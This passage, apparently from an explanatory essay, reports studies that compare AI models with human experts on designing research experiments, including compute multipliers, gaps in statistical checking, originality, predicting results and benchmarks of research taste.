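For comparison, they recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant subjects, had at least two attempt each task without AI help in designing experiments, and took the best attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time,

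where both times are what it took to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time needed, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models are therefore much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the margin by which they surpass it grows more slowly.

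The experts were still better in some ways. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method so that models had to find their own measure of progress, which is usually closer to real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on those tasks, though with so few of them the drop could be chance.

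They also had a model classify 540 of the official solutions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions, so the result doesn't show that AI cannot invent. With forty hours on one chip, nobody has much reason to try something entirely new.

Another of their experiments comes closest to testing taste in the usual sense. They described 1,173 experiments to various models, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score won't change and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about 2030.

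Nobody can wait twenty years to see which problems were worth choosing, so tests of strategic taste have to use another standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research using only papers available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models roughly matched the researchers on broad directions but were far behind them on specific approaches.

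Both standards reward agreement with the researchers of the day. In 2008 most machine-learning specialists would have given a proposal to train deep networks a low score, and the next year's papers would have supported their judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by scoring actual results, but those results come within days. A researcher in 2008 who had 40 hours on a single processor to train a program to recognise objects in photographs would probably have done best with a support vector machine.
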